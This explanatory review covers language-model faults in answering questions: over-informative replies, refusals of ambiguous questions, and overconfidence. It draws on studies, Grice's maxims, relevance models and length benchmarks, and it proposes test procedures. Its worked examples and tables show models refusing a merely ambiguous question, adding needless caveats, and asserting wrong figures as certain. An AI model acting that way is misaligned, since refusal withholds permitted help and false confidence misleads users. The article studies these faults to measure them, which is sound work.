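# Over-informative answers, refusals of ambiguous questions and miscalibrated confidence in language models

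## Where the list of failures comes from and what counts as a failure

Language models are programs that generate text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models that companies have trained further to hold a conversation. Researchers usually score them by accuracy, the share of test questions they get right. A model can score well and still serve its users badly by burying a short answer in unnecessary detail, mishandling a question that has several meanings, or stating a guess as fact.

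These faults can occur together. Suppose someone writing a pub quiz asks a chatbot, "What's the most points scored in an NBA game?" The chatbot replies only that the question is too unclear to answer. When the quiz writer specifies a single team, the chatbot replies that the record is "definitely 184" and adds four paragraphs on the founding of the league and the arrival of the three-point line. The right figure is 186, and 184 was the losing team's score in the same game. *Answering Ambiguous Questions through Generative Evidence Fusion and Round-Trip Prediction* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses the original question, a real Google query, as an example because it has three readings: 370 points by both teams together, 186 by one team, and 100 by one player.

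The chatbot's first reply is a refusal because it declines to answer and offers no way forward, although one short clarifying question would have settled the matter. The second is over-informative because the history doesn't help a person who needs one number. It also sounds more confident than it should. Any speaker is sometimes sure and wrong, so a single wrong "definitely" is little evidence of miscalibration, which has to be judged from the pattern over many answers.

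### One sentence from 2023

The list of failures comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford study of how models and people differ in establishing mutual understanding. One sentence in its survey of related work names four undesirable patterns: over-informative question answering, refusal to answer ambiguous questions, miscalibration and overconfidence. The paper cites work for each pattern but doesn't discuss it. A reader could easily take the sentence for a summary of established findings, so it is worth checking what the cited works did.

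Refusal of ambiguous questions has three citations but the weakest support. *Mirages* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) is a position paper against giving dialogue systems humanlike features without good reason, and it does not test ambiguous questions. Its closest example is a sample reply to "Don't you love the feeling of sun on your skin?", which opens with a disclaimer about being an AI language model. But that question has one plausible reading, and the reply addresses it. *Mirages* also remarks that developers' efforts to keep systems away from contentious topics have created taboos, but a taboo concerns a question's subject rather than its clarity.

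Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) studied ambiguous questions in *AmbigQA*. They paid annotators to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several. Often the ambiguity wasn't apparent from the wording. For instance, the first Harry Potter film "came out" on 4 November 2001 if the user means the London premiere and on 16 November if the user means the release in cinemas. The task was to produce all the plausible answers and pair each with a rewritten question that fits only that answer. Their main system was not a chatbot but was built on BART, a text-generating model that they trained for this one task. Their scoring compares lists of answers, so it has no category for a refusal.

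Gao and colleagues worked on the same task with a system that reads far more of Wikipedia before answering. They fault the earlier system for giving an average of 1.17 answers per question when annotators had found 2.19. It usually answered only one reading of the question, which is close to the opposite of refusing.

None of the three works measured refusals by a chat model. In the sentence just before the list, Shaikh and colleagues write that current systems "usually guess what the user intended", which suggests that they answer ambiguous questions rather than refuse them. Guessing and refusing call for different corrections. On the evidence cited in 2023, refusal of ambiguous questions is a hypothesis, and rates for it have to come from other studies.

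The remaining citations fit their labels better, though some fit more closely than others. For over-informative answering, the list cites *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023), which found that most of the models tested added irrelevant information, while people added information that served the questioner's goal. Listeners welcome such useful additions, so an over-informative answer is a fault only when the addition does not serve the questioner's purpose. For example, if the chatbot had told the quiz-writer that the record game went to triple overtime, that detail might have supplied a second quiz question.

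Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. High accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration, and a mediocre model that is right only 60% of the time is still calibrated if it puts its confidence at 60%.

Two works support the use of the word "miscalibration". One, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), compared the probabilities that two OpenAI models assigned to their chosen answers on medical licensing questions with how often those answers were correct. Where the average probability was about 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 only 55%. This is good evidence that GPT-3.5 was miscalibrated and that GPT-4 was much better calibrated. However, the evidence concerns multiple-choice options, and a user in conversation never sees those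 probabilities.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, inserted phrases of certainty or doubt into trivia prompts and measured the effect on accuracy. GPT-3 averaged 47% accuracy after doubtful phrases such as "I think it's" and 40% after confident ones such as "I'm certain it's". The researchers suspect that models imitate how people use such phrases in writing, without the phrases reflecting any real uncertainty. This is a reason to distrust a model's confident wording, but the study did not measure how well the model's own confidence matches its accuracy.

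For overconfidence, the list cites *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020), which found that the chatbot BlenderBot answered about 29% of trivia questions confidently and got only 14% of those right. Overconfidence is miscalibration in which confidence exceeds accuracy, so the list names the same fault twice, first as miscalibration in general and then as one form of it. The list leaves out underconfidence, in which a model hedges answers that are nearly always right and its users learn to ignore the hedges.

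All these works date from 2020 to 2023, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The list is still useful for knowing what to look for, but it isn't evidence of how current models behave.

### The standards behind the word "fault"

The philosopher Paul Grice supplied the usual grounds for calling such behaviour faulty. In 1975 he argued that people in conversation assume one another to be cooperating, and he set out four maxims for how they do so. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, so four paragraphs of basketball history break it. Under his maxim of quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for, which rules out "Definitely 184". Mielke and colleagues extend this maxim to cover such cases by requiring speakers to be truthful about how much they know as well. A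 chatbot may still guess, provided that it words the answer as a guess.

A bare refusal also breaks the maxim of quantity by giving too little, but common ground explains the problem better. Common ground is what the people in a conversation mutually know and assume, and whether a question is ambiguous depends on it as well as on the words. Two friends who have spent an evening arguing about Wilt Chamberlain, the player who scored the 100 points, would both take "the most points in an NBA game" as a question about players, without noticing any ambiguity. A chatbot that gets the same words at the start of a conversation doesn't have that shared context.

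People build missing common ground with what linguists call grounding acts. Shaikh and colleagues count three kinds: clarifying questions, acknowledgements such as "I see", and follow-up questions that ask for more. In their experiments, models' replies contained fewer of these acts than people's did. Clarifying and follow-up questions look alike, so they cite a test for telling them apart, which is to put "O.K." in front of the question. "O.K., did you watch the game?" sounds natural because the speaker has understood and wants to hear more. "O.K., do you mean a team or a player?" sounds odd because nobody accepts a remark before working out what it meant. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that a system that used a grounding act at every turn would soon irritate its users, so more of them are not always better.

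Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, adapted Grice's maxims to conversations between people and AI. They kept all four, reworded them as requirements on a response, and added two of their own, benevolence and transparency. Several of the requirements map closely onto the faults on the list:

- Under quantity, a response should contain enough information and no unnecessary details.
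- Quality covers both truthfulness, meaning agreement with the facts, and honesty, meaning agreement with what the speaker knows. A lucky guess worded as certain knowledge is true and still fails on honesty.
- Relevance requires a response to address what the other person needs, and Miehling and colleagues infer from this a duty to seek clarification when the need is unclear.
- Transparency asks speakers to make the limits of their knowledge clear. They added it partly because models hesitate to say "I don't know".

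Their maxim of quantity concerns how many units of information a response contains, while their maxim of manner, which covers clarity and organisation, concerns how efficiently the response conveys them. A reply can therefore be too long in two ways. "The record for one team is 186, and the league began in 1946" contains a fact the quiz-writer did not need. "In answer to your question about the record, the record that you are asking about is 186" adds no information but uses more words than necessary. Both replies have excess length, which is text beyond the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient, but only the first is over-informative.

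Miehling and colleagues report several objections to Grice's maxims. Some critics find the maxims too vague to use, and others doubt that they apply between unequal parties whose goals may conflict. Miehling and colleagues grant that a person and a commercial chatbot are unequal, but reply that holding both to the same maxims makes each more predictable to the other. They also concede that "sufficient" and "unnecessary" are matters of judgement, which nobody can settle without the context of the conversation. A fair test must therefore specify who is asking a question and why, because the question alone does not determine how much information is too much.

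### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, lists among the defaults in the first version, from 2024, asking clarifying questions when necessary, expressing uncertainty, and being "thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". In the version of October 27, OpenAI (2025) explains that clarifying questions guard against misreading what the user wants, and that expressing uncertainty limits the damage when the model understands the task but gets it wrong.

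The current version of the Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganisation around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The spec still explicitly covers uncertainty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. For unclear requests, a new subsection explains how earlier conversation, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend. The guidance on length has changed most. Citing the changelog, the German site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules and that style should now follow the user's preferences. A long answer is then wrong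 mainly when the particular user did not want one, which brings the rule close to the test of purpose for over-informative answers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Deciding whether to answer or ask for clarification is one of those difficult cases. The Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI states that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

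The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company's Claude models should act, takes a similar position. It asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. It also counts adding needless caveats and refusing reasonable requests as failures of over-caution.

### Ways to respond to an ambiguous question

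An ambiguous question has two or more plausible readings with different answers. An underspecified question leaves out something the answer depends on. For example, "How many points did he score?" is underspecified if nobody has mentioned a player. The basketball query is ambiguous, and a model can respond to it in several ways.

| Response | Possible reply to "What's the most points scored in an NBA game?" |
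|---|---|
| Answering | "100, by Wilt Chamberlain." |
| Listing readings | "370 by both teams together, 186 by one team, 100 by one player." |
| Asking | "Do you mean by a player, by a team, or by both teams together?" |
| Abstaining | "I don't know, but the league's record book will have it." |
| Refusing | "That question is too unclear for me to answer." |

Abstention means not committing to an answer, so a reply that only asks a clarifying question is an abstention. A refusal is an abstention that leaves the user with no way forward. A tester who counts every abstention as a refusal will mark a good clarifying question as a failure. A model can also answer and state its assumption, as in "100, if you mean by one player", which is safer than a bare answer because the user can correct the assumption. The Spec of February 2025 recommended both approaches under one heading, which Mowshowitz,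 in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, gives as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate".

Researchers disagree about which response is best. Min and colleagues chose to list readings because a clarifying question prolongs the user's search, while a list gives a complete solution at once. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead proposes asking, so that the user's reply identifies the intended reading. It supplies 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question, for training and testing systems to do this. The quiz-writer can read a list of three short figures in a few seconds. Listing works less well when there are dozens of readings or each needs a page of explanation. If the conversation has already made clear that the user means a single player, the other two figures don't resolve any ambiguity, and the list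 is an over-informative answer.

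## How to test whether extra information is relevant

A test of relevance has to start from the questioner's purpose. Tsvilodub and colleagues illustrate this with a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, where a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" A bare "no" is true and, under classical theories of meaning, a complete answer, but the customer must then ask what else there is or leave. "No, but we have iced coffee" gives more information than the customer asked for and saves them from having to ask a second question.

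People decide whether to add such information based on what the questioner seems to want. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* describes an experiment by the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which a caller asked liquor-store employees, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" Employees were more likely to give the actual price if the caller had first said "I want to buy some bourbon", and more likely to answer just yes or no if the caller had first said "I've got $5 to spend", since that was all the caller needed to know.

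### Questions as decision problems

In *Questioning to Resolve Decision Problems*, van Rooy (2003) (also spelled van Rooij) argued that whether a statement fully answers a question depends on the context, and that the decision facing the questioner determines how useful an answer is. Anton Benz developed a related account in 2006. A decision problem has four parts: the possible states of the world, the options open to the questioner, a number for how good each option would be in each state, and the questioner's beliefs about which state is likely. If she always picks the best option, the value of her position is

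V = max over options a of Σ P(w) × U(w, a),

where P(w) is the probability she gives to state w and U(w, a) is how good option a is in that state. A useful answer changes her beliefs so that she can choose better.

The bartender doesn't know the customer's decision problem and has to infer it. The Rational Speech Act framework, a family of models in which speakers and listeners reason about one another, supplies a way to do this. Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant answers to polar questions*, applied it to yes-or-no questions in three steps:

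1. A literal respondent would answer only "yes" or "no".
2. The questioner picks the question whose literal answer would help her most. Someone who wanted coffee would have asked about coffee.
3. The actual respondent works back from the question to the likely purpose, then weighs how much each possible answer would help against the cost of giving it.

Linglib, an online library of formal models of language, has a simplified version that can be checked by hand. It assumes that a customer who asks for iced tea has a five in eight chance of wanting iced tea, and a one in eight chance each of wanting iced coffee, soda or Chardonnay. The usefulness of each drink comes from people's ratings, here on a scale from 0 to 10. For someone who wants iced tea, iced coffee scores 5.69, soda 3.61 and Chardonnay 2.37. Hearing about no drink has a value of 3.4, which the researchers fitted to their data.

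Iced coffee is worth 9.52 to a customer who actually wanted coffee, 3.96 to one who wanted soda and 2.55 to one who wanted wine. The expected value of mentioning it is (5 × 5.69 + 9.52 + 3.96 + 2.55) ÷ 8, or 5.56. The table below shows expected values after subtracting one point for each drink named.

| Answer | Expected value | Drinks named | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No." | 3.40 | 0 | 3.40 |
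| "No, but we have iced coffee." | 5.56 | 1 | 4.56 |
| "No, but we have soda." | 4.24 | 1 | 3.24 |
| "No, but we have Chardonnay." | 3.31 | 1 | 2.31 |
| "No, but we have iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay." | 7.13 | 3 | 4.13 |

The fitted model uses weights of 0.96 instead of 1 and adds a small bonus for information about what is in stock, but neither changes the ranking. Iced coffee is the best addition, while adding soda or Chardonnay is worse than adding nothing. The full list has the highest value before penalties are subtracted because it also helps the few customers who wanted something else.

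The ranking depends on the penalty for mentioning each drink. If the penalty were less than about 0.8 points, the full list would become the best answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people may list everything less often than models do because people are more sensitive to the effort of producing words. If a system produces words with almost no effort, this scoring gives little reason for it to stop at the iced coffee. The customer still has to read or listen to the whole list, so a tester should base the penalty on the customer's effort rather than the system's.

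### Two experiments with people

For their first experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues recruited 162 people online and excluded four who failed an attention check. Each participant read four short scenarios, or vignettes, from a set of 30 and typed a reply to the question at the end. Each vignette left out the target, which is the thing the questioner asks for, and offered three other options:

- The competitor is the best substitute for the target, such as iced coffee.
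- The similar option resembles the target but suits the purpose less well, such as soda.
- The unrelated option does not suit the purpose, such as Chardonnay.

The vignettes came in pairs, and the competitor in one was the unrelated option in the other. A model therefore couldn't do well on both just by favouring the more common word.

*Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) reports that participants offered the competitor alone in 52% of answers, no option in 20%, the similar option, with or without the competitor, in 18%, and every option in 10%. Almost nobody offered the unrelated option alone. The full model of Hawkins and colleagues predicted 62% for the competitor, 22% for no option, 14% for the similar option and under 1% for the full list. It ranked these answer types correctly by frequency but underestimated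 how often people list everything.

Iced coffee is a useful substitute for iced tea, but it also resembles iced tea, so participants in the first experiment might have matched drinks by resemblance without considering the customer's purpose. The second experiment tested these two explanations by changing the context while keeping the question and the options the same.

*Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, by Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins, gives an example in which a friend asks, "Do you have a blanket?" and you have bubble wrap, a pillow, a sleeping bag and a carpet. The competitor is the sleeping bag if the friend is having people to sleep over, but the bubble wrap if the friend has to pack a large mirror. In both cases, the pillow is the item most like a blanket and the carpet is unrelated.

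The researchers recruited 130 people for this experiment and excluded 11. Each of the 12 vignettes had two contexts, and no participant saw both contexts of the same vignette. Participants changed what they offered to suit the context. Resemblance to the target can't explain this change, because the target and the options were the same in both contexts.

In a smaller study, Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke showed 50 participants replies that said "no" and offered the competitor, and asked why each reply was reasonable. About 43% of the explanations cited the questioner's goals or wishes, another 20% cited features that mattered for the goal, such as a drink being cold and non-alcoholic, and 21% cited general similarity. The researchers call this mild support for their account.

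The formal model is less reliable as a measuring tool. When Hawkins and colleagues fitted it to the two experiments, the weight on usefulness was 0.96 for the first and only 0.29 for the second, with the rest going to how much an answer reveals about the situation. A tester can rely on the finding that people adapt their answers to the questioner's purpose, but shouldn't assume that the model's weights carry over to new questions.

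### What GPT-3 did with the same questions

Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the same vignettes to a range of language models and studied OpenAI's GPT-3 most closely. They tested it with no example and with three kinds of help placed before the question: an example with its answer, an example with an explanation of the reasoning but no answer, and an example with both. The table gives the percentage of each type of answer in the second experiment.

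| Answer | People | GPT-3, no example | GPT-3, explanation only | GPT-3, example answer only | GPT-3, answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor alone | 33 | 6 | 28 | 54 | 45 |
| Item most like the target | 10 | 9 | 4 | 18 | 14 |
| Other similar options, or a mix of them | 33 | 31 | 21 | 15 | 22 |
| Unrelated option | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Every option | 3 | 42 | 39 | 0 | 9 |
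| No option | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 13 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Without an example, GPT-3 listed every option in 42% of its answers, compared with 3% for people, and offered only the best alternative in 6%, compared with 33% for people. With an example that included both an answer and an explanation, full lists fell to 9% of answers, and answers offering only the best alternative rose to 45%. When the example had the explanation but no answer, full lists still made up 39%, so most of the reduction depended on seeing the answer.

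There are two reasons to doubt Tsvilodub and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-3 outperformed people when it had an example answer. First, after seeing only an example answer, GPT-3 offered the unrelated option in 8% of its answers, which people almost never did. It may have learned from the example to offer one alternative without reliably picking the right one. Second, the order of the options helped the models. People saw the options in random order, but the researchers always put the competitor first for the models, to give them the best chance. A program that simply repeated the first option would have got a perfect score. The fixed order weakens the evidence that GPT-3 succeeded with examples, but not that it failed without them, since it then listed every option even though the best one came first.

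These figures are now out of date, and they can also change sharply between versions of one model. Davinci-003, the version in the table, never gave a bare "no" in either experiment, while its predecessor, davinci-002, gave one in up to half of its answers under some prompts.

### Later tests

In 2025, Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke reused the 30 vignettes from the first experiment to test GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and newer OpenAI model. They used separate prompts to have the model suggest what the questioner might want, rate how useful each option would be for that goal, and propose possible answers. They then combined the results by ordinary calculation. This method came closer to the human pattern than a single prompt with a worked example and its reasoning.

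GPT-4o-mini's ratings of usefulness had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings. It therefore had the information needed to rate iced coffee as more useful than Chardonnay, so irrelevant additions don't necessarily come from an inability to judge usefulness. It did worse at judging whether a longer answer was true in the situation, and versions that relied on those judgements predicted too many unrelated offers. The researchers also note that dividing the task uses more computation, which might account for some of the gain. They didn't test GPT-4o-mini on the plain question without an example, so there is no figure to compare with GPT-3's 42%.

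*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on whether they add something useful that the user hasn't asked for. Newer models have since overtaken these. The benchmark has 198 scripted conversations with 624 scoring points. For each point, another model wrote the pass criteria before the reply was written, using only what the user had already disclosed.

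Some points come early in a conversation, when a single detail implies an unstated need. Others come later and require the model to combine several details. The rest come after the user has signalled that the task is finished. In one example, a user who has planned an event installation signs off by mentioning that they will load the hatchback tomorrow. The model passes if it suggests packing the car in reverse order of installation, so that the things needed first come out first, but fails if it just wishes the user a safe drive.

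The best pass rates were 73% for single details and 75% for combinations, but only 37% after the task was finished, where 14 of the 16 models scored below 20%. Harfi and colleagues had a model classify 1,079 failures after the task was finished, from eight models. About 44% were generic closings and 45% repeated work the model had already delivered, so the models often added something at the end, but it wasn't useful.

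Human ratings support the idea that people welcome useful additions. Raters preferred the replies that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote after seeing the pass criteria to its ordinary replies in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties. However, they were judging scripted conversations, not help with their own plans. The scoring of individual replies is also uncertain, since the model that judged them agreed exactly with the human majority on 29 of 45 sampled items. The published criteria also reward a useful addition without limiting what else the reply contains. A model could pass by making ten suggestions of which one is good, which is close to what counts as a fault in the iced-tea test.

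### When redundancy helps the listener

People also give redundant information, which complicates any comparison that uses human speech as the standard. When only one of three pins is small, people often ask for "the small blue pin" although "the small pin" would be enough. This seems to break Grice's maxim of quantity. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence that such additions follow a pattern. People add an unneeded colour more often than an unneeded size, and more often when the objects in view vary a lot. When only one banana is in view, they don't mention its colour if it is yellow, but they almost always do if it is blue.

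Some researchers concluded from this that speakers are not economical, or that they mention whatever stands out visually. Degen and colleagues offer a Bayesian explanation, in which the extra word makes the listener more likely to find the right object. Their model does not assume that a word is simply true or false of an object. For example, a pin can be more or less small, and the speaker and listener may disagree about which pins count as small.

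To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose there are three pins, one big and blue, one big and red, and one small and blue, and the speaker wants the small one. Suppose also that "small" fits the small pin to a degree of 0.8 and each big pin to a degree of 0.2. A listener who hears "the small pin" then picks the right one with a probability of 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 67%. If "blue" fits blue pins at 0.99 and red ones at 0.01, and the two words' degrees of fit multiply, "the small blue pin" raises the probability to 80%, because the colour makes the red pin very unlikely. If the small blue pin is instead among two red pins, one big and one small, a listener who hears "the blue pin" is already right 98% of the time, and adding "small" raises this only to 99%. This matches people's habit of adding colour more freely than size.

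The argument shows that a test shouldn't penalise every word that wasn't strictly necessary. A test can still penalise the mention of Chardonnay or the four paragraphs of basketball history, because neither helps the listener achieve the purpose of the conversation. The argument also shows that people's general pattern of redundancy is what a helpful speaker would produce, though some individual redundant words may still be unhelpful.

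### Why length is a poor substitute for relevance

*Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) gives a reason not to substitute word counts for judgments of relevance, even though counting words is much easier. In the study, language models worked together to build a structure of toy blocks. Three models acted as directors, each seeing one side of the finished structure, and a fourth acted as the builder, which could see none of the sides. The directors sent instructions over 20 turns, and the researchers scored each of the builder's moves from 0 to 6 for correctness.

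Across all directors, the length of a message had almost no relation to whether the builder's next move was correct. The correlation was −0.008 for both GPT-4.1-mini and the stronger builder, GPT-5.4-mini. When the small model Qwen3.5-9B was the director, GPT-4.1-mini tended to make more failed moves as messages grew longer. Across all directors, however, longer messages to GPT-4.1-mini went with slightly fewer failed moves.

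Irrelevant content did more damage. Some directors kept giving instructions after their own side was complete, and when either builder followed one of these, its move was more likely to fail. VanderHoeven and colleagues therefore rank irrelevance as a more serious fault than excess quantity, and inaccuracy as worse than either. They base the ranking on each effect's statistical significance, which measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size. The listeners were also models, which don't get bored or stop reading, so the result is weak evidence of how much length a person will tolerate.

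### A procedure for testing relevance

The following procedure adapts the second experiment of Tsvilodub and colleagues and repairs the weaknesses described above.

1. Write at least a dozen vignettes that end in a yes-or-no question to which the true answer is "no". In each, list a competitor, a similar option and an unrelated option, and leave out the target.
2. Give each vignette two contexts with the same question and options but different purposes, so that the best option changes, as it does between the sleepover and the mirror.
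3. Add vignettes in which no option helps and a bare "no" is the best answer. The original set always contained a useful alternative, so a model that offered something every time would never have paid for the habit.
4. Ask several people to rate how useful each option is for each purpose. Do this before any model answers, so that the replies can't influence the standard.
5. Put each version to the model several times in a fresh conversation, without an example, and shuffle the options each time. Have a group of people answer the same versions.
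6. Record which options each reply mentions. Then sort the replies into competitor alone, similar, unrelated, every option, no option and other.
7. Compare the model's shares with the people's, above all the share that lists every option. Then check how often the model's choice changes with the purpose. A model that offers the pillow in both contexts is matching words, however short its replies are.
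8. For additions that are not on the list, such as background facts or advice, ask raters what the questioner could do or decide better because of them. Count an addition as irrelevant if they can name nothing, but accept a redundant word that makes the answer easier to understand or act on.

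## How to measure excess length

A program can measure an answer's length, but judging its relevance requires people who know the questioner's purpose. Length alone is little evidence of excess, because explaining how to change a tyre takes more words than naming a capital city. A measure of excess length therefore has to compare each answer with the shortest one that would be sufficient.

### Counting from the shortest sufficient answer

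Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a test called YapBench around this idea. It has 304 English prompts for which a short reply is enough. For each prompt the researchers wrote such an answer, called the baseline. There are three categories:

- 60 prompts contain little or nothing to answer, such as "42", "help", "thanks" or a row of dots. The baseline is a brief request for clarification or an acknowledgement such as "You're welcome."
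- 126 are factual questions with one short answer, such as a capital city or a chemical symbol.
- 118 ask for a single line of code or a single computer command, and the baseline is that line alone.

The score for one reply is

excess = max(0, L − B),

where L is the length of the reply in characters and B is the length of the baseline. Counting characters keeps the comparison fair, because models differ in how they divide text into tokens, the words and word fragments that they process. Formatting symbols don't count, and neither does any separate reasoning that a model produces before its final answer.

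For the prompt "Who wrote 1984?", the baseline is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters including the space. A model that replies "George Orwell wrote 1984." uses 25 characters and scores 12. If it adds "The novel appeared in 1949 and describes a totalitarian state.", the reply grows to 88 characters and the score rises to 75. The reply "Orwell" is shorter than the baseline but scores 0, the same as the baseline itself.

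Borisov and colleagues then take the median score in each category, so that a few very long replies have little effect, and average the three medians with equal weight. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, has medians of 18, 36 and 14 extra characters, which average 22.7, the lowest result of the 76 models. The table gives the figures for some of the others.

| Model | Unclear or empty prompts | Factual questions | One-line code | Average |
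|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427.0 |

Excess length differs widely between categories, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 had the lowest excess of all 76 models on factual questions, but it wrote a median of 272.5 extra characters when the prompt contained almost no information. GPT-4o was fairly brief on those prompts but long-winded about code. Someone choosing a model for a coding tool should therefore compare the results for code rather than the averages.

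Small differences in the ranking also mean little. Borisov and colleagues estimated the margin of error by repeatedly resampling the prompts. GPT-5.2 averaged 86.8 ± 16.7, and the same model with its reasoning mode on averaged 89.8 ± 22, so the two averages are indistinguishable.

Newer models tended to be slightly wordier. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21, so release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation in excess length. With so few models, a correlation that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten even if there were no trend. The results support the view that newer or more capable models aren't necessarily more concise. They cover models available by the end of 2025. Borisov and colleagues keep a live leaderboard for later models and have published the prompts, so a tester can run them on any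 current model.

### What the score misses

The researchers set the baselines themselves, cutting each answer until any further cut would have made it wrong or unclear. They rewrote or dropped prompts on which they kept disagreeing. They acknowledge that some subjectivity remains, but do not report how often they agreed. For counting the lines in a file, their baseline is just the command "wc -l file.txt". That is enough for a programmer who has forgotten the command, but a beginner may not know where to type it.

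The score also doesn't depend on whether the reply is right. "H. G. Wells" has 11 characters, so it would get a perfect 0 as an answer to the question about *1984*. Borisov and colleagues argue that the factual and coding prompts are so easy that almost any model will answer them correctly. This is plausible for the core answer, but the surplus text can also contain mistakes, so a tester should check both. When they asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, then added that Pluto is larger, at 2,377 km. Borisov and colleagues print this reply as an example of wordiness without mentioning the error.

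Counting characters treats all extra text equally, whether or not it helps the reader. When asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that scientists define deserts by low precipitation. A person who expected "the Sahara" might think "Antarctica" alone was a mistake, so the explanation could be part of a sufficient answer. The model then ranked the three largest deserts, which is harder to justify.

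Borisov and colleagues sent each prompt on its own, without the standing instructions that companies add to their chatbots. People who use the same models through an app may therefore get longer or shorter replies than the table shows.

### What the extra text consists of

A character count can show that a reply is too long, but not what to remove. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) looked at both. The researchers gave 12 models 1,024 questions from each of five datasets and compared the replies with the datasets' target answers, most of which were written by people. For questions people had typed into Bing, the target answers averaged 23 tokens, GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies 40 and GPT-4o mini's 128. Phi-3-mini's replies averaged more than 1,200 tokens on every dataset, including one whose target answers averaged four. The researchers cut replies off at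 about 2,000 tokens, so Phi-3-mini was probably often failing to stop, which is a different problem from explaining too much.

These target answers are a looser standard than the YapBench baselines because nobody had trimmed them to the minimum, but they cover questions that need paragraph-long answers as well as one-word ones.

Two of the researchers then assigned each stretch of text in 500 replies from ten models to one of six categories. Each percentage is the average share of a reply that falls in that category.

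| Category | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | "Paris", for the capital of France | 42% |
| Additional helpful information | Paris is a centre of art and culture | 21% |
| Irrelevant information | A remark about American recipes after naming Columbus | 18% |
| Explanation | The steps for adding 2 and 2 | 11.5% |
| Conversational text | "I hope that helps!" | 5% |
| Redundant information | A closing summary of what the reply has just said | About 2% |

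On average, more than half of a reply went beyond the core answer, though much of the extra text was information or explanation that some users would want. The 18% for irrelevant text comes largely from the Llama 3 and Phi-3 models, so it isn't a reliable estimate for other models. The researchers didn't separate right from wrong answers, so the 42% includes confident mistakes. They agreed reasonably well on the 50 replies they both marked, and disagreed most about what counted as redundant.

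In about 19% of the replies, the minimal answer didn't come first, usually because the model opened with pleasantries. A program that kept only the first sentence would therefore sometimes delete the answer.

### Wordiness as a sign of uncertainty

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, studied models that stay wordy after an instruction to be brief. They call this verbosity compensation and liken it to the way people hesitate when they are unsure. They read through wordy replies that were at least partly wrong and found five types:

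- Ambiguity is a vague reply, such as "It is very large" when the question asks for the size of a dataset and the answer is 3,029.
- Repetition reuses the words of the question. Asked whether the genus *Dracula* or *Pistacia* has more species, a model replied "Pistacia has more species", where one name would have been enough. It was also the wrong name.
- Enumeration lists several candidates in the hope of including the right one, as in "Pig, donkey, rabbit" for a question about bunny costumes.
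- Excess detail adds facts that nobody requested, such as a sprinter's time when the question asks only who was fastest.
- Excess formatting adds symbols such as unneeded quotation marks.

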